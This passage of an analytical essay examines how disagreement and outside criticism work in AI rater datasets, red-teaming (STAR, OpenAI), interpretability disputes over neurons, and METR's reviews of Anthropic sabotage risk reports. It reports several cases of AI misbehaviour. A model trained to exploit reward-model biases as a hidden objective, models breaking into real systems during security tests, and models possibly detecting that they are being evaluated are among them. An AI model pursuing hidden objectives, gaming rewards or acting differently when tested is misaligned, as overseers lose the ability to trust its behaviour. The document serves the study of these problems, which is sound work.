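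These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that demographics barely helped to predict DICES ratings. If 45% of one group and 55% of another call a conversation unsafe, the two majorities disagree, but knowing someone's group is little help in guessing that person's answer. Checking whether the rules also fit new raters from the same groups would be a stronger test.

Even a rule that passed might not reflect values. Some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Their ratings were consistent, and a model could learn to predict them, but the raters had misunderstood the instructions. Others thought it was unsafe for the chatbot to dodge a hateful remark without rejecting it, and the instructions did not specify whether dodging was enough. Oesterling and colleagues say that their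 method shows who disagrees about what, but not why.

Demographic categories are still useful for recruiting raters, but researchers who want to know whether values explain a disagreement should ask raters about their values, just as the chatbot slant survey asked people about their political party.

### The reasons behind the scores

DIVE's raters could add a comment to any rating. They commented on 16.8% of their ratings, and a third of the raters wrote nothing. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the 5,372 comments and found moral concerns that the task had no category for, including a sense of purity and disgust.

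The comments show that people can agree on a score for different reasons. Shown a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 raters objected that it was sexual and 18 that it was a stereotype (they could choose both). A developer who saw only a high harm score might make the secretary's clothes more modest and leave the stereotype in place.

Some disagreements also have little to do with values. Another prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, and 28 raters called the result violent while four said it was not harmful. Several wrote that the paint could pass for blood, and one pointed out that the description said it was paint. Whether to consider the caption when judging a picture is a question about the task, which the organisers could settle with one sentence in the instructions.

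When people rate outputs alone, a developer can learn which outputs divide them, roughly how many object, and whether the same people keep objecting. The developer can use this to decide where to look more closely, but not to decide whether the objectors have seen something that would persuade the other raters, because nobody has tried to persuade them.

Judged by Longino's conditions, DIVE does well on publicity because anyone can download and reanalyse the ratings, as Saakyan and colleagues did. The raters shared a scale, though not a definition of harm. But the verdicts changed only in a simulation, and Rastogi and colleagues do not report that any developer altered an image model or a safety policy as a result. Every score carries the same weight, whether or not the rater understood the picture, whereas tempered equality would give more weight to a better argument. Raters who lacked the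 cultural background to judge a picture could answer "unsure" and explain why, but they had no way to ask someone who had that background.

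## Red-teaming in which testers' disagreements are examined

DIVE's raters could write down the reasons for their ratings of its pictures, but no other rater had to read them. *STAR*, by a team at Google DeepMind (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), describes a red-teaming method that adds the step of reading other raters' reasons. Two people judge the same conversation and explain their verdicts. If they disagree, a third person reads both explanations and then gives their own verdict.

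The team tried the method in January 2024 on a language model it does not name. In the trial, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with the model, and 286 people judged the results. Many did both jobs, so 313 people took part in total, all living in the United States.

### Instructions that steer the testers

Testers who can choose what to attack tend to repeat attacks that work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a review of six exercises, found that testers with little time kept returning to risks where harmful output was easy to get, so harder risks could go untested.

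In STAR, software writes new instructions for each conversation. They specify which rule of its safety policy the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of user to imitate, such as someone looking up information. The tester chooses the topic. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also specify a target group by race, gender or both.

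Because the software combines these elements at random, the team could compare the results much as it would in an experiment. Looking at race alone or gender alone, it found no significant difference in how often the model produced hate or stereotypes about each group. When it looked at race and gender together, it found that the model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men.

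Weidinger and colleagues also compared STAR's coverage with that of three other sources: Anthropic's early red-teaming, a 2023 public contest at the DEFCON hacker conference, and conversations that real users had flagged. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them all by meaning into 20 clusters. The following shares are calculated from their counts.

| Source | Share of conversations in its three largest clusters | Subjects of those clusters |
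|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56% | Gender and race bias, racism, medicine |
| Flagged by users | 55% | Advice, software and images, refusals |
| Anthropic | 52% | Help with malicious acts, fiction and sexual content, crime |
| DEFCON | 43% | Refusals and AI training, personal data, passwords |

By this measure STAR was no broader than the others. Its advantage was control, since the testers mostly tested the areas they were instructed to. But the people who write the instructions have to think of a harm before testers will look for it. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users flagged and only 1% of STAR's. Some of that gap isn't missed harm, because users also flag answers that are merely useless. Still, the values in the safety policy probably shaped STAR's coverage more than the testers' own values did.

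### Judges from the group concerned

When a tester had attacked a particular group, members of that group normally judged the conversation. Doctors and other medical professionals judged the medical rules, and fact-checkers judged claims about public affairs. Weidinger and colleagues treat experience of prejudice as a form of expertise, and think the people affected by a harm have the best claim to judge it. Neither argument depends on members of a group sharing the same values.

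To see whether matching mattered, the team gave some of the conversations to outsiders. Members said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders said so in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For both rules together, members found a breach in 45% of cases. The outsiders' combined figure is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables.

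The written reasons suggest that the two sets of judges differed in more than strictness. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to flattering generalisations about it. Outsiders were more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to accept a refusal or disclaimer as good enough. Recognising a veiled insult takes knowledge that members are more likely to have. Whether a chatbot should rebuke its users is closer to a question of values, on which outsiders were sometimes stricter.

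Matching made no clear difference to the attacks themselves. Members of the target group got the model to break the intended rule in 26% of conversations, and outsiders in 29%.

### What the third reader adds

Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". A third reader, the arbitrator, reviewed the conversation if the ratings were at least two points apart, which meant the judges disagreed about whether the rule was broken. Judges who answered "probably broke" and "probably didn't" also disagreed about this, but nobody reviewed those conversations because the ratings were only one point apart.

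Arbitrators usually accepted part of each judge's case, and Weidinger and colleagues compare them to a courtroom judge writing a verdict. In one conversation, a user asked about controversial women and the chatbot named only conservatives. The arbitrator saw why one judge objected, but could not think of a woman who was as widely controversial and not conservative, and so concluded that the list was a coincidence. This reasoning does answer the judge's argument, but it rests on a background assumption that the most inflammatory women in public life are on the right, which a conservative arbitrator might well have questioned.

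In that example, it is hard to tell whether the reasons or the arbitrator's own values decided the verdict. Weidinger and colleagues do not report how many verdicts the reasons changed, and they had no comparison group of arbitrators who judged without seeing the reasons. Because the first two judges had split, a third rating would have produced a two-to-one majority even if the arbitrator had not read the reasons.

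An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would send each disputed conversation to several arbitrators and show the reasons to only half of them. If half of all arbitrators would find a breach without seeing the reasons, two chosen at random would disagree 50% of the time. If reading the reasons raised that share to 80%, two arbitrators would disagree only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If disagreement did not fall, the verdict would depend as much as before on who got the case. A fall would show that the reasons persuade people, though bad reasons can do that too. Researchers could check for this by adding a factual mistake to some of the reasons.

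STAR's matching rule also limits which disagreements an arbitrator sees. If two Black women disagree about a possible insult to Black women, the case goes to a third Black woman. Her values may be very different from theirs, but the team recorded participants' religion, not their politics or moral views. Disagreements between members of a group and outsiders, which the team measured, would not normally reach an arbitrator.

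The reasons are more clearly useful to whoever writes the rules. They showed that people disagreed about whether a story that depicts a stereotype "promotes" it, and whether bull riding counts as "dangerous". A clearer definition could settle the bull riding question. The fiction question is harder, because people who value artistic freedom may want different rules from people who fear that such stories make contempt seem normal.

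STAR comes closer to Longino's idea of criticism than DIVE does, since an arbitrator has to consider the judges' competing arguments. But according to the arbitrators' instructions, neither judge would learn of the decision, so the judges could not reply or change their minds. The paper also does not report that Google changed the model or its safety policy as a result.

### Who decides what counts as harm

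Most red-teaming seems to involve less deliberation than this. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. All had a background in computer science, most were doctoral students, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields.

Ten of them reused existing collections and often adopted their definitions of harm. One referred to an "inherited definition of toxicity". Others relied on their own judgement. One researcher removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test because he disagreed with its creators' labels. A team testing for prejudice kept only the social stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. These decisions may have been sensible, but people with similar training made them, and someone from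 another country or profession might have asked for a justification.

In companies, testers are often told what to look for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters*. A tester at a social media company had to check a fixed share of a list of banned keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. With such a list, a tester can find out that the chatbot uses a forbidden word but has no occasion to ask whether the word should be forbidden. When asked whom they were protecting, testers gave vague and varied answers, including teenagers, credulous people and the company's own customers.

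Several testers found problems that their superiors did not want to hear about. Testing usually began once the product was complete, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious flaw is most expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defending side win. Another tester's team found a fundamental weakness in a weather-prediction system, and furious managers ordered the team to stop its attacks. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

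These disputes were mainly about money, deadlines and rank. Adding testers with different values would not have helped much, because the same managers could have overruled them. That is a failure of tempered equality, which can block criticism from any source. The study is small, covers one country and relies on the testers' accounts, so it shows how objections can get lost but not how often they do.

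### Consulting the people at risk

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude from earlier research that affected communities are often absent from safety testing or "tokenized", meaning that developers consult them but give them no power over decisions. The practitioners in China rarely drew on research with users either. Some employers brought in experts instead, with mixed results. Psychologists helped one company build a therapy chatbot, but people were confused or annoyed when the chatbot sent them the psychologists' standard questionnaires, which the company had to shorten.

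In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who work at Microsoft Research, warn that repeatedly asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. They add that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the problems red-teamers find are ever fixed. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that non-disclosure agreements often hide the details.

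One test of whether consultation is real or token is whether the people consulted can change the definition of harm. STAR paid its participants at least a living wage and gave special weight to members of the groups under attack, which is more than many projects do. But those members applied rules that Google had already written. They could object to a rule in their comments, though nobody had to answer.

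### How OpenAI chooses outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company recruits outside red-teamers. It calls for people with "diverse perspectives and worldviews" and lists professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages as characteristics to consider when putting a team together. The expertise OpenAI wants depends on the model. For GPT-4 the priorities included natural science and cybersecurity, and for the image generator DALL-E 3 they included misinformation and biased pictures.

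OpenAI's criteria for recruiting testers do not include political or moral outlook. People from several countries and professions will probably differ somewhat in their values, but OpenAI could meet all its criteria and still recruit only people who agree about, say, how much sexual content an adult should be able to create. The checklist for red teams that Feffer and colleagues propose similarly includes questions about demographics, expertise, incentives and possible blind spots, but none directly about members' values.

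OpenAI's staff usually make the first decisions about what to test, and outside testers can then suggest other areas. The testers record how risky they think each finding is and explain how they decided. The company then decides whether the finding breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, but the company makes the final decision.

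Some findings did lead to changes. Testers got past DALL-E's protections against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened them before release. Others noticed that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI developed safeguards and tests for that. These changes don't show that different values helped, because few people would have defended either behaviour once somebody had found it. Better evidence would be a case in which OpenAI at first thought an output acceptable and a tester with different values persuaded it otherwise.

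### Finding a failure, calling it a harm and ranking it

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 20 of whom saw red-teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts. On this view, a tester's values seem irrelevant, because a socialist and a libertarian can check equally well whether a prompt makes a model reveal a password.

Once somebody has chosen the target, technical skill and a variety of methods probably do matter most, and STAR's similar success rates for members and outsiders give no reason to think otherwise. But values help to determine the target. One of the interviewees suggested that new categories of harm could guide the search, depending on "what humans value more". A civil libertarian might check whether a chatbot refuses to write political satire, while someone worried about family life might check whether it encourages teenagers to keep secrets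 from their parents. Either could find a failure that the other would not have looked for. This benefit is plausible, though none of these studies measured it.

Deciding whether an output is harmful depends more directly on values. Some interviewees did not know how to judge a model that agrees to a dangerous request but gives useless instructions. The model fails if the test concerns its willingness to help, but perhaps not if the test concerns danger to the public. Another researcher was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis because the law where he worked differed from that in his home country. STAR's evidence is most relevant here, since its judges noticed different things in the same kinds of conversation. However, it compared demographic groups, so it supports the case for differing values only indirectly.

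STAR's scale measures how certain a judge is that a rule was broken, not how severe the breach is, so a judge can choose "Definitely broke the rule" for a trivial breach. Developers with limited time still have to rank failures by severity. One of the interviewees chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because he considered it more severe than fake news about celebrities, though a politician or an actor might have disagreed.

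Suppose a chatbot insults a user once in every 1,000 conversations and gives dangerous medical advice once in every million. Insults are then 1,000 times as common, so if both faults are equally hard to fix, the medical one should come first only if a piece of dangerous advice is more than 1,000 times as bad as an insult. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad will start with the insults, and someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad will start with the advice, even though they agree about every output and how often it occurs.

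A team whose members all put the ratio at 100 might never notice that its priorities depended on that number. With a more mixed team, the developer could ask each tester for a ratio, start with the repairs that come near the top of everyone's list, and ask the testers to argue about the rest.

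## Interpretability findings checked by rival research groups

Raters and red-teamers judge what a model produces, while interpretability researchers try to explain how the model produces it by studying the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply. A good enough explanation could support safety claims that are hard to establish by testing alone, such as the claim that a model has no hidden aim. Rival groups have checked this work in two ways. In late 2026 they argued in public over whether single neurons are understandable, and in 2025 four teams searched the same model for an objective its makers had planted.

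### What a claim about a neuron asserts

A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the result to a running total that later layers read. Someone who calls a neuron "the Titanic neuron" is claiming that text about the Titanic activates it, and usually also that it pushes the model towards words related to the Titanic. Researchers can check the first claim by running the model on new text, and the second by switching the neuron off.

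Several explanations can fit the same measurements. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it to support the then-standard view that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

The usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 is hard to interpret alone because it fires for both cats and chairs. With one concept per pair, a hundred neurons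 could represent 4,950 concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. Teams that mapped the same model this way got different results.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also respond to several concepts when there are no more concepts than neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is cat + car and another's is cat − car, where "cat" and "car" stand for how strongly each concept is present. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are as many neurons as concepts, and adding the two activations and halving the result recovers "cat". Someone who looked only at which pictures activated the first neuron could not tell this arrangement from superposition.

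### Cats, cars and pool tables

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish the cat-and-car neuron in 2020. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and his colleagues had misread it, and that it detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra pictures make the new explanation better, because a neuron that merely stored cats and cars together would not be expected to respond to a pool table.

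The earlier reading relied on the background assumption that a neuron's meaning should be a kind of object. Cammarata now asks himself how he would describe a neuron if he could not use groups of nouns. He had seen the pictures hundreds of times before he tried this, and then noticed the V within seconds. He had worked on understanding neural networks throughout, so nothing suggests that a change in his values exposed the assumption.

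Cammarata also thinks that many neurons acquire related meanings during training, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would put unrelated meanings in one neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas on Cammarata's account the neuron's training history connects its meanings.

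Cammarata's headline figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says the figures depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron's weak activations, for instance, include stories about voyages in general and steam engines.

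The main dispute is over Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the definition too loose and that several of the examples still looked mixed to him. In one case, Cammarata examined a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. He decoded the addresses and found more "pr" words. That was good investigative work, but an inventive person can find a link between almost any two things, and a researcher who keeps looking until he finds one will rarely conclude that a neuron has several unrelated meanings.

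The change since 2023 is also smaller than it looks. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, interpretable. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports that when Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the rise, but better tools or a more generous definition could.

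### Three later studies, three measurements

Before Cammarata returned to neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits, the chains of units behind a particular behaviour, can be as sparse when built from neurons as from a sparse autoencoder's features. Three studies followed his essay in November 2026. Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) re-examined the field's objections to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The third, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), was a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong.

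| Study | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | How much worse one model predicts text without its weakest neuron activations | Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the prediction error by 2.9% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Whether a neuron's output adds two unrelated concepts at once | It did in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| inneratom-ai | How many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9% | Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number |

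None of these results confirms the 90% figure, because they all measure something else. The difference between input and output matters most for Shone and Dunlap. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" when the text concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix hacking with the Bible if judged by the text that activates it, but is simple if judged by its output. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of this neuron and still classify it differently, if one assumes that meaning lies in the input and the other assumes that it lies in the output.

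Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which had been another reason for giving up on neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Tigges and colleagues partly answered the charge of looseness by testing whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behavior. An AI judge that had read a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the description "ships" would probably pick out passages about the Titanic almost as well as "the Titanic" would. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate it token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only where the neuron fired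 strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

In the reply, inneratom-ai applied Goodfire's own criterion, a 2.9% rise in error, to more models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure also left out a component of its model that is always on. With that component included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

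Whether this makes large models "clean" depends on the reader's purpose. The falling share is encouraging for a scientist asking whether networks are organised sensibly, but an auditor who has to read the neurons behind a decision has twenty times as many to read.

This part of the dispute meets several of Longino's conditions. The models are open, the arguments are public, and the critics adopted a standard the other side had chosen. Some criticism also seems to have had an effect. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to make clear that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. But there is still no agreed rule for what counts as one concept, much as the immigration researchers had none for classifying disciplines. inneratom-ai will need such a rule for the labelling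 study it plans to run to test the 90% claim.

### Enthusiasts, specialists and money

Reactions to the essay differed mainly by expertise. Two OpenAI employees called it potentially historic, while thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that the excitement came from people outside interpretability and that specialists thought the essay was merely "fine". Specialists knew about earlier work on neurons, so they had less reason to be surprised.

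Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also gains financially if people believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These financial interests are a reason to want replications from people with nothing to gain, whatever their politics or hopes for AI, though they don't show that anyone skewed a result.

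*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of leading models at less than 0.01%. The two percentages do not contradict each other, because someone could know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little about how they work together. Hilton also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. This objection involves values more directly, because how much it matters if the public becomes too hopeful depends partly on one's values. Cammarata believes he offers hope to people in AI safety who have had little of it, though he also says some readers have taken his claims too far.

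### Four teams and a planted objective

Researchers have no known correct answers against which to check claims about the neurons of Qwen3-32B. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model for which they did have a known answer, because they had given it a hidden objective themselves. The objective was to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model automatically scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model can learn to exploit any biases in those scores.

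In the two main steps of its training, the model read invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then practised exploiting most of them. Afterwards it also exploited biases it had read about but never practised exploiting. This suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of odd habits.

Four teams then looked for concerning behaviour in the model and tried to explain its cause, without knowing what the objective was or how the training had worked. Three teams could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The remaining team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

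If that team had been the only one, its report would have described an unsuccessful search, and a developer might have quoted it as evidence that the model was safe. The other teams' success shows that there was something to find and gives a reason to doubt audits that rely on prompts alone. However, the comparison covers only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The better argument for access is that two of the methods the successful teams used required it.

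Comparing the successful teams is also useful, because a misleading autoencoder feature and a misleading document in the training data are different kinds of mistake. A conclusion that both methods support is therefore less likely to be an artefact of either.

The experiment varied the teams' access and let them choose their own methods, but nobody selected the teams for having different values. Marks and colleagues had also decided the right answer in advance by planting one objective for every team to find. In an ordinary audit, the auditors must decide for themselves which of a model's tendencies are worth reporting. One auditor might regard a chatbot that praises everyone's poems as manipulative, while another thinks it harmlessly kind. Different values could help with that decision, but the experiment largely removed the need to make it.

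### What the explanation is for

Rival research programmes often share an aim and disagree about how to reach it. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers changed direction in 2025 after finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December by Nanda and his colleagues, described a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods that make measurable progress on practical safety problems. Cammarata thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people most care about. Nanda and Cammarata both want safer AI, so much of their disagreement is about which research will prove useful, and results could settle it.

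The standard for judging a finding depends on the judge's values. Someone who values understanding for its own sake can count a correct explanation of the cat-and-car neuron as a success even if nobody uses it, whereas DeepMind's practical standard would require it to help with a task. Neurons have a mixed record by that practical standard, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and they help an auditor find hidden behaviours that a model has learned through further training.

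People outside the field may want something different. A person whose loan application a model has rejected needs to know what would have changed the decision, and a complete catalogue of the model's neurons might not tell them. Neither the argument over neurons nor the blind audit deliberately included people with aims like these. Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting on the future of interpretability in August 2025, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes it as a gathering of academic and industry researchers. Including both universities and companies brings in different methods and incentives, but it does not ensure that anyone wants explanations for a different purpose.

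### How complete an explanation must be

A partial explanation can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. The successful audit teams only had to find one objective in the model, not understand all of it. To claim that a model contains no such objective, a developer needs to have searched almost all of it, and inductive risk determines how thorough that search needs to be.

Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and let k be the share of the places it could be that researchers have understood well enough to recognise it. If they find nothing, either the model is safe, which had probability 1 − p, or the mechanism is in the part they have not understood, which had probability p(1 − k). When a missed danger is C times as bad as a false alarm, releasing the model is the cheaper course if p(1 − k)C < 1 − p. This rearranges to

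k > 1 − (1 − p)/(pC).

For a prior probability of 10%, the right-hand side is 1 − 9/C.

| Cost of a missed danger (C) | Share researchers must understand before release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% |

Evaluators can therefore accept every finding in an interpretability report and still disagree about releasing the model. An evaluator who sets C at 10 needs very little from interpretability, while one who sets it at 1,000 will mainly care about what the researchers could not explain and is likely to question them about it. A team whose members all set C at 10 might never ask those questions. This is the most plausible way for a difference in values to improve interpretability work, though neither episode tested it.

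Using Cammarata's 90% as k in the formula would be a mistake, because the figure counts neurons with one main job, and a dangerous mechanism could be a combination of neurons that are each easy to describe. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs probably do nothing interesting, but researchers would still have to find the ones that do.

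The formula also assumes that the part researchers have not understood is no more likely to contain danger than the part they have. Goodfire's sparsity result shows why that assumption needs checking. Removing the weakest activations barely changes a model's average error, but a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations barely affects an average. An evaluator worried about rare catastrophes would want to know what those activations do before anyone ignores them.

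## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Marks and colleagues knew what their four audit teams were supposed to find. But when a developer assesses a model it sells, nobody knows the right answer, and the developer has an interest in a reassuring one. Since October 2025, Anthropic has allowed METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, to publish criticism of several of its risk reports. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, though it has often rejected much of the argument for it.

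### An answer that Anthropic had to correct

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had seen the unredacted report, samples of test data and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. It had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it is weaker evidence if training has rewarded or penalised its content.

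Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. During the exchange, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant, though some of the final objections were new.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote an internal review of the same report, and they too endorsed the verdict but doubted some of the reasoning. Bowman and colleagues credit the two reviews jointly with substantial changes to their account of the threats and to how Anthropic trains its models, so it is hard to say which team caught most of the problems. The correction about the chain of thought is an exception, because METR's question prompted it. The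 internal team had drafted its review early in METR's work, but Anthropic's first answer to that question was still too reassuring.

The two endorsements count for less than two independent ones would, because METR read the internal team's draft while preparing its own review.

A similar discovery followed in August 2026. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while staff were assembling material to share with METR, they noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Both times, Anthropic found the mistake itself, but only after an outsider had a reason to see the evidence.

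### Six days of revisions

In early 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agreed but raised two main objections. Anthropic relied on tests of the model's behaviour without closely examining whether the model could tell it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, apart from a survey of 16 employees.

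METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version and another draft internal review, and it asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers reassured it. When METR wanted to know more about an automated scan for training tasks that might reward the model for seeking power, Anthropic supplied further results and said that people had checked the 4% of tasks on which the scan failed. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in one experiment, which made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to suspect unnoticed problems in others.

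Anthropic received METR's draft on 25 February and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as a source of dangerous goals. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals.

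Both main objections remained. Anthropic could fill gaps in its reasoning in six days, but measuring evaluation awareness properly would have required new experiments. METR added that it was more confident in the verdict because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The right conclusion from the wrong evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in May 2026. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR agreed with the claim but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it.

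Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic expected AI research to be an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the model presumably could not automate those either and that the risk was therefore very low. The claim about entry-level researchers depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer rule much out.

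The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

The rule for inductive risk, p > 1/(1 + C), shows how lenient that cutoff is. A 50% threshold suits someone who sets C at 1 and so considers wrongly ruling out the ability no worse than a false alarm. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, which is the threshold when C is 99. Neither side discussed C, but the answer options on the survey form implied a view of how large it is.

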